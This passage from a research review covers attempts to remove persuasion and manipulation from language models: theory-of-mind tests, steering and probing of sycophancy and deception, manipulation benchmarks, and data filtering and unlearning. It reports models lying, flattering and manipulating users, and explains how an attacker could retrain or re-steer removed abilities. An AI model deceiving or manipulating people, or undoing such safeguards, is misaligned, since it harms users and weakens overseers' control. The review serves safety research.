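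In the second experiment, the human targets almost never chose a proposal that was worse, judged by their assigned values, than the one the bot would have chosen, and in 19% of games they chose a better one, so they weren't simply gullible. In some of o3's successes, cooperative partners chose a proposal that both could accept. The experiment is therefore better evidence about persuasion than about manipulation.

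The samples were also small. The researchers excluded 182 games from the second experiment and 224 from the third because the target's first choice did not fit the target's values. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games. When the researchers relaxed their exclusion rules, the difference between o3's revealed and hidden results in the third experiment was no longer statistically significant.

o3 may still have some grasp of other minds. When it could see what the bot knew and valued, it chose the right facts about three times as often as people did. Moore and colleagues think that o3 could do this by matching listed preferences to listed facts, without any idea of how beliefs cause actions. Even if so, a con artist who could do the same with real victims would still be dangerous.

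Earlier results suggest the main difficulty was asking questions. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview, an older OpenAI reasoning model, on the same game. It won 78% of revealed games but did 11 percentage points worse than people in hidden ones. In modified versions of the hidden game, o1-preview won about 60% of the time when the prompt included an example of a successful game, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly at each turn between asking and disclosing. These figures are rough because each variant had only 20 games. The models without reasoning training did not improve in any variant.

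Still, o1-preview evidently had much of the skill but was not inclined to use it. This is discouraging for developers, because a model that rarely asks its listener questions may look harmless in a test, yet one example in a prompt may be enough to change its behavior.

These experiments undermine the simple form of the argument from theory of mind. A model can persuade people without first finding out what they think, so persuasion doesn't always require the planning ability on which that argument is based. Persuasion may still be hard to remove, because if o3 succeeded through fluent language, familiar arguments and a steady supply of facts, it relied on things even more general than theory of mind.

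### Newer models on related tasks

Nobody seems to have published results on this game for a model newer than o3. That is a serious gap, because better training could teach a model to ask a few questions before arguing. Two related tests from 2026 include newer models, but their results support different conclusions.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to produce specific beliefs in fictional characters. The models had to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms so that each one saw or missed the right events, rather than persuade them through conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks that involved a false belief and was the only one of six models to beat people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 48%, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku completed one task out of 440.

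This task requires planning how to change a mind, which o3 had failed at in the hidden condition. But the characters did whatever the model told them, and their beliefs followed from what they had seen, so the model never had to discover anything by asking. In that respect the task is more like the revealed condition, where o3 had already done well. Slater and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. This is less reassuring for GPT-5, whose results for the two were much closer.

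Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, put several copies of a model in a simulated household, gave each copy different private information and limited their messages. On the hard tasks, none of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, succeeded in all three attempts at any task. Yet they correctly answered 45% of direct questions about what their partners knew.

The newer results do not support a general rule that models can describe a mind but cannot act on the description. The hard-set results look like strong evidence for such a rule, but the researchers had steered that set towards tasks that current models fail. On the standard set, the two Gemini models completed the tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly. Gemini Pro, for example, succeeded in 39% of attempts at the tasks and answered 28% of the questions correctly.

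### Damaging theory of mind inside a model

If some persuasion depends on theory of mind, a developer might want to know whether that ability sits in a part of the network that could be removed. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters can badly damage its performance on false-belief tests. In a model with eight billion parameters, that is about 80,000 of them.

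They found the parameters with a quantity called Fisher information. For each parameter θᵢ it is roughly

Fᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ (∂ℓₖ/∂θᵢ)²

where ℓₖ is the model's error on the kth of n theory-of-mind stories. The derivative measures how quickly the error changes when the parameter changes a little. Squaring it stops increases and decreases from cancelling out, and averaging over the stories gives a score for how sensitive the model's performance is to that one number.

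Changing the parameters with the highest scores damaged theory of mind, but it also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated the same scores on general web pages and left unchanged any parameter that mattered for both. They replaced each remaining sensitive parameter with the average of the untouched ones in its part of the network. They tried changing different very small proportions of the parameters and reported the one that hurt theory of mind most, which tends to exaggerate the damage somewhat.

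The test had eight types of story, two with false beliefs and six controls. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the change, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Model | False belief about contents | False belief about location | All eight types | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66 → 32 | 48 → 20 | 62 → 49 | 6.1 → 7.5 |
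| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88 → 96 | 68 → 64 | 61 → 52 | 8.3 → 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 → 25 | 43 → 13 | 67 → 43 | 6.9 → 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 19 → 55 | 11 → 13 | 38 → 38 | 7.5 → 8.2 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 74 → 73 | 61 → 63 | 62 → 63 | 7.8 → 7.7 |

Changing the same number of parameters at random had virtually no effect, so the parameters the method selects matter more than most. It is less clear that they underlie theory of mind. Changing them raised Llama 3 8B's perplexity by about a fifth, which isn't trivial. Llama 3 8B Instruct improved on false beliefs about contents, and its average fell because it did worse on the control stories, including those in which the character has looked inside the container and knows the truth.

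The damage also affected abilities that have little to do with understanding minds. Most of the models became worse at repeating a passage word for word. Most also scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Scores fell more in subjects such as logical fallacies and moral scenarios than in general facts or high-school mathematics, where some scores improved.

Wu and colleagues trace this to positional encoding, which is how a model represents word order. When a model processes a word, it compares that word with earlier ones to determine which of them matter. Most of the models in the study use rotary encoding, which rotates the numbers representing each word by an angle that depends on the word's position. The difference between two words' angles indicates how far apart they are. The sensitive parameters were concentrated where this signal was strongest, and changing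 them disrupted the comparisons between words. In one part of Llama 3, attention that had gone to words like "the" and "of" went to commas instead.

This would explain why false-belief stories suffered. To know where Sally will look, a reader has to track whether she left before or after someone moved the marble. In a news release from Stevens Institute of Technology, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says models form internal "beliefs" using patterns that track word positions and relationships.

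Results from Jamba, which does not use rotary encoding, support the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that changing its parameters did not make it worse at theory of mind, whatever proportion they changed, and even improved it slightly. Jamba is only one model, and it differs from the others in more than its encoding. But it did as well as they did on this test of theory of mind, so theory of mind does not always require the fragile parameters found in the other models.

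Damaging an ability in this way is different from removing knowledge. A person with blurred vision may fail a reading test about French history without having forgotten any of it. Similarly, a model that loses track of word order may fail a test question about Sally but still have in its weights everything it learned about how people behave. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a little further training would restore the scores, or whether the damaged models were any less persuasive. Given what o3 did without planning, the models might have remained quite persuasive as long as they could still produce a coherent argument.

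The small number of parameters also doesn't guarantee that removal would leave the model's other abilities intact. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that theory of mind in language models is functionally integrated with pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, such as understanding that "can you open the window?" is a request. If the two abilities share mechanisms, even precisely removing theory of mind would damage the model's ability to hold an ordinary conversation.

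### Adding a model of the opponent

Researchers have had more success in adding theory of mind to a persuader than in taking it away. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained small models to persuade other language models, with two extra components:

1. The persuader lists three objections that its opponent might have to the claim.
2. A separate classifier reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the opponent agrees with each objection.

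The persuader receives both before it writes its next argument. Han and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding arguments that changed the opponent's stated agreement with the claim. As a baseline, they trained the same models with rewards but without the extra components.

A three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 moved its opponents by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale before training, 14.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 17.5 with the full method. GPT-4o, a far larger model, moved its opponents by 12.5 points. A small Llama model moved its opponents by 12.4, 21.8 and 24.4 points at the same three stages, so most of its improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning.

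The classifier contributed a lot. Against the opponent used in training, Qwen averaged 19.2 points with the full method but only 11.9 when Han and colleagues removed the classifier and kept the list of objections. Giving Qwen the opponent's real attitudes instead of the classifier's estimates raised the average only to 19.4. Putting the same information into the prompt of an untrained Qwen did not help at all, so the model had to learn how to use it.

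The training also changed how Qwen argued. It repeated itself less than the version without the components, relied less on emotional and social appeals, and made more use of concessions, common ground and answers to objections the opponent had not yet raised. So understanding the opponent better made Qwen more like an honest debater, at least in style.

The gains were not universal. Qwen did slightly worse with the extra components than without them against one of the two opponents it had not faced in training, and it barely beat its untrained version against the other. The experiments also tested persuasion only on models, not on people. People read 100 of the conversations and mostly agreed with the opponent models' reports of how far the models had been persuaded. This shows that the reports were believable, but not that the same arguments would persuade a person.

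*ToMAP* shows that part of the ability to model an opponent can be a separate component, which a developer can leave out. But anyone with an open model and enough computing power can add one. Its parts are ordinary: a list of likely objections and an estimate of how the opponent feels about them.

### Other uses of the same ability

A teacher whose pupil thinks that 0.15 is larger than 0.9, because 15 is larger than 9, has to identify that false belief before choosing an example that will change it. Care workers need to notice that a patient who says "I'm fine" may be trying not to worry her daughter. In a negotiation, each side needs to work out what the other wants most and what it might give up. Even routine assistance can require planning to change a belief. Slater and colleagues give the example of an assistant that draws a user's attention to flight data so that the user realises a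 friend's plane will be late.

Protecting customers from fraud also requires understanding other minds, because recognising a scam means seeing what a caller wants the customer to believe and how the caller would benefit from that belief.

The case for removing theory of mind therefore depends on the kind of persuasion. When a cooperative listener will respond to a stream of plausible facts, the persuader may hardly need theory of mind, so it is a poor target. Removing it could leave a model that is still persuasive but less able to notice that its listener has misunderstood or is frightened.

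Theory of mind matters more when the listener is guarded or the persuader must choose what to reveal. The rational bot is an extreme case, and a suspicious employee who gets a call from someone claiming to be the IT department may be a more realistic one. In such cases, weakening a model's theory of mind would probably make it a worse manipulator. But it would also make the model a worse teacher and negotiator for the same reason, and no experiment has yet removed the harmful use while sparing the others. A model's tendency to probe people for weaknesses may be easier to change than its ability to understand them, though o1-preview's improvement after a single example suggests that a determined user might be able to undo such a change.

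## Whether manipulation is one identifiable thing inside a model

A developer who wants to remove manipulation has to identify what to remove. It could be a pattern inside the network that appears when the model manipulates someone but not when it persuades honestly. It could also be a single behavioural tendency, in which case reducing manipulation in sales conversations would also reduce it in negotiations. Researchers have had some success finding such patterns, though mostly for flattery and deception rather than manipulation as a whole. They have found much less evidence of a single tendency.

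### Reading persuasion from activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to guess something about the text. Given the activations h, it computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W holds one row of weights for each possible answer, b adds a constant to each answer's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts W and b and leaves the model itself alone.

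In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on activations from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. One probe estimated whether the persuader in a conversation had persuaded the listener. Another classified the persuader's strategy as an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility, and five more estimated the listener's personality traits. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each possible answer. The researchers tested the probes on DailyPersuasion, a set of dialogues between language models, and on PersuasionForGood, in which one person asks another to donate to charity.

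On DailyPersuasion, the persuasion probe correctly classified 91% of the listener's turns and 95% of whole conversations. High accuracy on whole conversations is easier to reach because persuasion succeeds in most of them. A cruder probe, trained on single turns, classified 97% of the conversations correctly but only 68% of the turns. On the human conversations, the main probe did best around the middle, where people usually say whether they will donate.

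The other probes are harder to judge. The strategy probe came closer to GPT-4.1 Nano's estimates than Llama did when asked directly. But GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about which strategy a turn used, so there was no reliable standard for judging the probe. For personality, no method did best on every trait, which is unsurprising because a short chat about charity reveals little about a person's character.

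Some mistakes suggest that the persuasion probe partly detected friendliness. In one failed appeal, its estimate rose at the end, when the two people wished each other a nice day. The human dataset had few failed appeals, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more. A probe could have gained some accuracy just by distinguishing GPT-4.1's writing from people's.

Llama was reading conversations between other parties. The results show that its activations contain information about whether persuasion is working, but they don't show where Llama's own ability to persuade comes from.

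### Why a readable concept may not be a cause

Even a probe on a model's own behaviour can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, gives several reasons. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the concept, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. The model's later layers may not use the information the probe finds. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise.

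In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for truth and falsehood. They told Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true, and applied an existing truth probe to its activations. They then split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a small number of recurring patterns. They ranked the features first by how closely each lined up with the probe, then by how much a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False".

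Of the 100 features the probe weighted most heavily, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive. Chance would have produced fewer than one, so the probe had still found something relevant.

Tiwari and colleagues next deleted features and counted how many answers changed. Deleting features that appeared on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. In a stricter test, the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and deleted them on the other half. The difference was smaller there, with shared features changing 12% of answers and probe-only features changing 8.5%.

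Deleting the probe's own features shifted its reading about five times as much as deleting the shared features did. A developer who used the probe to check whether a removal had worked would therefore have preferred the deletion that changed the model's behaviour less. Neither deletion fixes lying. In a test on 800 statements, deleting the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way, and the model's answers did not become more accurate.

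### Steering flattery

Researchers can test for a cause more directly by changing the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering. They first collect activations from text that shows a behaviour and text that doesn't, and subtract one average from the other:

w = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations. As the model writes, they add a multiple of it:

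h′ = h + αw

A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, applied this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. They studied agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a sycophantic model agrees, even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally. Its response looks the same as when it agrees with a user who correctly says 6, since it repeats the user's number both times.

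In Qwen3 30B, an open model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. The table shows the effects of steering, in percentage points averaged over layers.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in the other two |
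|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Agreeing with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Agreeing with true claims | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreeing with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreeing with true claims | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This helps a developer who wants a model to stop endorsing mistakes without starting to contradict people who are right. But it also means that removing flattery requires targeting at least two behaviors, because a model that has stopped agreeing with false claims may still praise everyone.

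Earlier researchers successfully steered sycophancy as if it were one trait. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture, so adding it shifts all of them at once. The same would presumably be true of a "manipulation" direction averaged over guilt trips, lies and false deadlines. Steering with it might work quite well, but that would not show that these tactics have a common source.

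The praise result is less useful than the agreement result, because Vennemeyer and colleagues did not separate sincere praise from insincere praise. They showed that a model can praise people less, but not that it can stop flattering them and still encourage a nervous pupil. For agreement, they could check each claim against the right answer, but there is no such check for praise or for most manipulation.

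### How much different lies have in common

Lies are easier to check than flattery, and there is stronger evidence that different kinds of lies share a mechanism. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it a reason to. The directions for these two kinds of lying had a cosine of 0.52 for made-up claims and 0.44 for omissions, while unrelated directions had a cosine of about 0.01. Steering against either direction reduced both kinds of lying. In scenarios where the model had fabricated something unprompted, steering against the direction from instructed lies made 97% of its answers honest, and steering against the direction from spontaneous lies made 86% honest. Random directions also made 35% honest, so some of these lies were easy to disrupt. There were also few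 such scenarios to test.

Steering worked best with directions that Luikham took from the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. But a probe at that same token correctly predicted whether the model would lie spontaneously only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

*The Point of No Return* (2026) also supports a shared mechanism. It studies attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Replacing the activations of a small set of heads with activations from honest reasoning cut the likelihood of a sentence committing the model to deception by 58% in one reasoning model and 53% in another. Doing the same to random heads cut it by 10% to 14%. The chosen heads also had an effect in quite different deceptive situations.

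Detection gives a less unified picture. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested deception probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets. They measured how often a probe scored a deceptive response higher than an honest one, where guessing would give 0.5. A standard probe averaged 0.69 and the best general probe 0.72. Using the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.80, although the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. On one dataset, in which models were pressured to contradict facts they had learned, the standard probe scored 0.37, worse than guessing.

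However, a probe trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.99 on nine of the ten datasets. Each kind of deception was easy to detect on its own, perhaps partly because of quirks in the dataset, but the signs of one kind often failed to identify another. Manipulation is likely to vary even more, since it includes misleading people with true statements and pressuring them emotionally, as well as lying.

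### What else changes

A direction is a useful target only if a developer can adjust it without ruining the model. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 traits and had GPT-4.1 score the results out of 100. For a group of undesirable traits that included manipulation and deception, steering scored 71 and prompting scored 69. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51 and prompting scored 89. They conclude that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but does not reliably supply knowledge, such as the details of Curie's life.

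If that is right, manipulation behaves more like a disposition than a body of facts. Steering also produced worse answers than prompting. Averaged over all the traits, relevance was 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence was 49 compared with about 88. The drop may have been smaller for manipulation alone, and turning a trait down may do less damage than turning it up. Bas and Novak also found that the gap in activations between examples with and without a trait did not predict how well steering would work, so a clear gap does not guarantee control.

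Steering can also miss much of what training can change. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested steering with directions for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, and with one built from examples of persuasion. None of the four steered models tried to persuade anyone of plainly harmful ideas. But fine-tuning on text from an evil persona raised the rate of such attempts from 0% to 82%, a risk that a developer who checked only the steered models would have missed.

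Researchers can make a similar change permanent by training it into the weights. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models to lose hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security by altering their activations on texts about those subjects. In one version, they trained Zephyr 7B, an open model, to remove the part of those activations along a truth direction. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions fell from 55% to 40%, and its score on the general exam MMLU fell from 58% to 52%. When they used a random direction instead, both scores changed by no more than a point.

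The comparison is imperfect because the random direction also removed little of the hazardous knowledge, and some of the exam loss may result from forgetting. But the damage to truthfulness spread to other questions even though the researchers had altered activations only on hazardous subjects and had trained the model to keep its activations on ordinary text unchanged. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues changed parameters sensitive to theory of mind, the changes also affected logic and word-for-word repetition.

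Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to delete deception from DistilGPT-2, a very small model with 82 million parameters. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko deleted the features most active on false statements and then tested the deletion by training the model on false statements. The ability to deceive returned every time, and perplexity on ordinary text rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed through the network and entangled with general language ability.

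This is weak evidence for that conclusion. "Deception" here meant producing a false statement on request, and training on 1,000 false statements would probably teach that to any model, regardless of earlier deletions. Most of the damage to ordinary language also occurred during retraining, not from the deletions. Kapelko did not delete random features for comparison, so we can't tell whether deleting the deception features was unusually damaging.

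### Manipulation in six situations

If manipulation were a single tendency, the models that manipulated most in one situation should manipulate most in others. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six environments. In each environment they varied the instructions, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, the rewards or penalties, and how much the model needed to manipulate to succeed.

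| Environment | What counted as manipulation | What affected it most |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating how much the model valued a shared resource | Penalty for lying |
| Debate | Moving jurors towards a false claim | Jurors' earlier views |
| Village Commons | Keeping tokens instead of paying into a common pool | Instructions |
| Sales | Misleading or false answers about a product | Quality of the product |
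| Committee | Rating a favoured candidate too highly in private | Quality of the candidates |
| Inbox Triage | Hiding emails on a topic the company disliked | Instructions, far more than difficulty |

Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in each of the first five environments, using scenarios in which the instructions permitted manipulation, and compared the rankings. For six models without ties, the rank correlation is

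ρ = 1 − Σd²/35

where d is the difference between a model's positions in two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. The average over the ten pairs of environments was 0.055, or almost nothing. The model that was most manipulative in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales.

Zaman and colleagues take this to mean that models have no stable propensity to manipulate. They may be right, but six models is a very small sample. A single correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and none of the ten was above +0.55. The study could easily have missed a moderate general tendency.

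The environments also measure different things. Keeping tokens in Village Commons is selfish, but a model can do it without misleading anyone. The Debate score depends on whether jurors change their minds, which is close to a measure of skill, while the Sales score counts misleading answers whether or not they work. A model that argues persuasively for assigned positions and describes products honestly would rank high in Debate and low in Sales without being inconsistent.

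The pattern of causes seems more reliable. Incentives or instructions mattered most when models misrepresented what they would do or took manipulative actions, and difficulty mattered most when they distorted facts. The researchers found this pattern in five environments and correctly predicted that all six models would respond less to difficulty in Inbox Triage. But the overall difference between the two groups of environments was not statistically significant, because there were so few environments.

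### Manipulation and general capability

A broader test suggests that manipulation is associated with something general. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) ran 13 models through 1,000 four-turn conversations on subjects such as shopping, emotional support and life decisions. GPT-4o played the user, and each tested model received a hidden instruction stating its objective. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies.

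Four models averaged totals above 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. They were among the five most capable models in the test, as ranked by a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers. The fifth, GPT-5.4, ranked second on the leaderboard but did not average above 30. Yue and colleagues suggest that capability raises the potential for manipulation, and that post-training or other safeguards may keep a capable model from acting on it.

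GPT-5.4 is the exception to this pattern. If capability alone produced manipulation, it should have scored high, but it scored low. It may have had the skill without the disposition to use it, as GPT-5.2 apparently did in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment. *CogManip* cannot confirm this, because a model that can manipulate but doesn't and a model that can't would both get low scores.

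A high total also doesn't necessarily mean that the manipulation was effective. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence were associated with much lower resistance from the simulated user, but strategic sandbagging, one of the three most common strategies, was associated with slightly higher resistance.

### Attempts and results

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine Google DeepMind experiments that tested Gemini 3 Pro with real people. They measured how often the model attempted manipulation separately from whether it influenced people. In conversations about public policy, telling the model to use manipulative cues raised the share of responses containing one from 8.8% to 30.3%. The additional cues made no detectable difference to whether people changed their views, agreed to sign a petition or donated part of their bonus. With or without that instruction,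 talking to the model strengthened and changed more beliefs than reading one-sided information cards.

Results differed by subject. When told to use manipulative cues, the model strengthened people's existing views about investments more often and changed more people's minds about food supplements. Without that instruction, it was worse than the cards at strengthening views about supplements. The supplement cards looked like reviews from a focus group, which may have made them unusually convincing. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether the model also manipulated more often on the subjects where it had more effect.

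Some cues may have backfired. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning other people and raising doubts about the listener's environment were associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. A model might also appeal to guilt mainly when someone is already resisting, which could produce the same correlation even if the appeals did not make people harder to persuade.

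A drop in manipulative cues is therefore poor evidence that a model has become less influential. A developer could train a model to stop using guilt trips and find that it still changes people's views on public policy just as much. Removing the cues would still be worthwhile if they are wrong in themselves.

### One skill with several habits

The weak correlations between environments are compatible with a single underlying skill. A model could have one general skill at choosing what to tell people and when, while its post-training discourages misleading answers about products but does nothing about one-sided debating. Zaman and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. Changing the instructions or the penalties changed how often the same model manipulated, so it evidently had the ability in both conditions.

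The evidence from inside the network also has a second explanation. A direction that controls deception might carry something like a decision to deceive, while the knowledge needed to deceive well, including what the listener believes and which story would be plausible, is stored in many other places. Luikham's result suggests something like this, since the most effective directions came from a point before the model had written any of its lie.

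If so, turning the switch off would change the model's disposition but leave the skill in its weights. With an open model, an attacker could try to turn the switch back on by steering in the opposite direction.

To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could find a direction for manipulation in one environment, remove it, and measure manipulation in all the others. They could then check whether the model can still persuade people honestly, and whether a few examples bring the manipulation back. If manipulation is a shared and separable skill, removing the direction should weaken it in every environment and leave honest persuasion intact, and the manipulation should be slow to return. None of the steering studies here measured how well a steered model persuades people, so even the first half of this test has yet to be done.

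## What data filtering and unlearning can remove, and what it costs

The most successful removals so far have targeted technical knowledge, where researchers can say exactly which facts a model should lose and use exam questions to check whether it has lost them. They can't do either for persuasion, but the results in biology and medicine are still the best guide to what a removal needs to work.

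### Filtering biology out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch without text on the biology behind weapons. Their filter has three steps:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects and lists their key terms.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them.
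3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and deletes those it judges to be about the unwanted subjects.

In the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the third step and deleted every document the word search found, 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier only in one version of the shorter final phase, where it reduced the deletions from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

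O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, then tested them on harmless questions about neighbouring subjects, such as how laboratories modify viruses. Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate a model's knowledge (on the original set, always picking the longest answer would score 46%), so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder test, which required rating each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests did not noticeably fall.

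The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the unwanted subjects. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much extra protection, because an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. They think good training data may be harder to obtain than computing power. The dataset and test questions they used, together with companion sets on other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make.

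An attacker who wanted to retrain a model in persuasion would not have this difficulty, because arguments, advertisements and sales emails are free on the open web. Many of them come with some record of how well they worked, such as votes or sales.

Filtering also did nothing to stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted text, prevented this, but every defence failed when the researchers trained the models further and also put the abstract in the prompt. An attacker who wants help with biology at least has to find the right paper, but a persuasion technique can be described in a few lines of the prompt.

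### Filtering single tokens

Unwanted knowledge also appears in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that was trained on English documents but learned basic French because some of them contained a phrase or two of it. Deleting every such document would remove a lot of useful English text along with the small amount of French.

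Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as a related subject that the model should keep. A classifier marks each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder.

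The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = C / C₀

The slowdown is C/C₀, where C is the computation used to train the filtered model and C₀ is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. The largest token-filtered model was therefore about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in computation, so the 7,000 figure presumably depends on extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one trained. But the slowdown grew steadily with model size, which is encouraging for developers of large models.

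On two medical exams, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They got slightly worse at biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects. Their written answers to health questions were often nonsense, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

These results depend on good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more, but then the model loses more of what it should keep. Labels for persuasion would probably be much worse than labels for medicine. In Jaipersaud and colleagues' study, annotators disagreed over strategy labels even though they already knew the speaker was trying to persuade someone.

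It is also unclear which tokens a persuasion filter would mark. The words "insert the catheter" are recognizably medical, but "your account is not safe" could come from an honest bank clerk or a thief, and no single token identifies it as manipulation. Rathi and Radford mention that a model should help people write good prose but not help with disinformation campaigns, but their experiments cover only medicine.

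Their filtered models also remained easy to control. After training to refuse health questions, the models with token removal refused twice as many as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only had to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That distinction would hardly help with persuasion, because a model whose training data contained no manipulative messages would still have been trained on all of their words in other texts.

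### How unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning takes less compute than filtering because the developer doesn't have to train a new model, but it starts with a model that already has the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that before any tampering, an unlearning method called circuit breaking worked about as well as their filter. They then trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text that wasn't about the forbidden biology. The filtered models did not improve, but the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered the knowledge, which had evidently stayed in their weights.

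O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues' earlier explanation that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities unchanged and adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. Further training can then remove the wrapper much faster than it could teach the ability from scratch. This fits the results of Deeb and Roger's relearning test.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on unwanted text in a random direction while holding its activations on other text steady. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens of retraining as the unlearned model to return to the unfiltered model's level on medical text. The model with loss masking needed three times as many, and the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

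That last figure is far smaller than O'Brien and colleagues' tenfold advantage for document filtering. The two teams used different models, subjects and unlearning methods, and Rathi and Radford measured the training needed for a full recovery, so the figures don't contradict each other. They suggest that the advantage of document filtering varies greatly from case to case.

If further training restored a model's unlearned ability to persuade, it would probably happen by accident. Companies routinely train models further on their own documents. A hospital might do this without including any text on pathogens, but few companies could avoid including text in which one person tries to persuade another. A shop's customer emails would be enough to retrain the model in persuasion.

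### When harmful text makes a model easier to control

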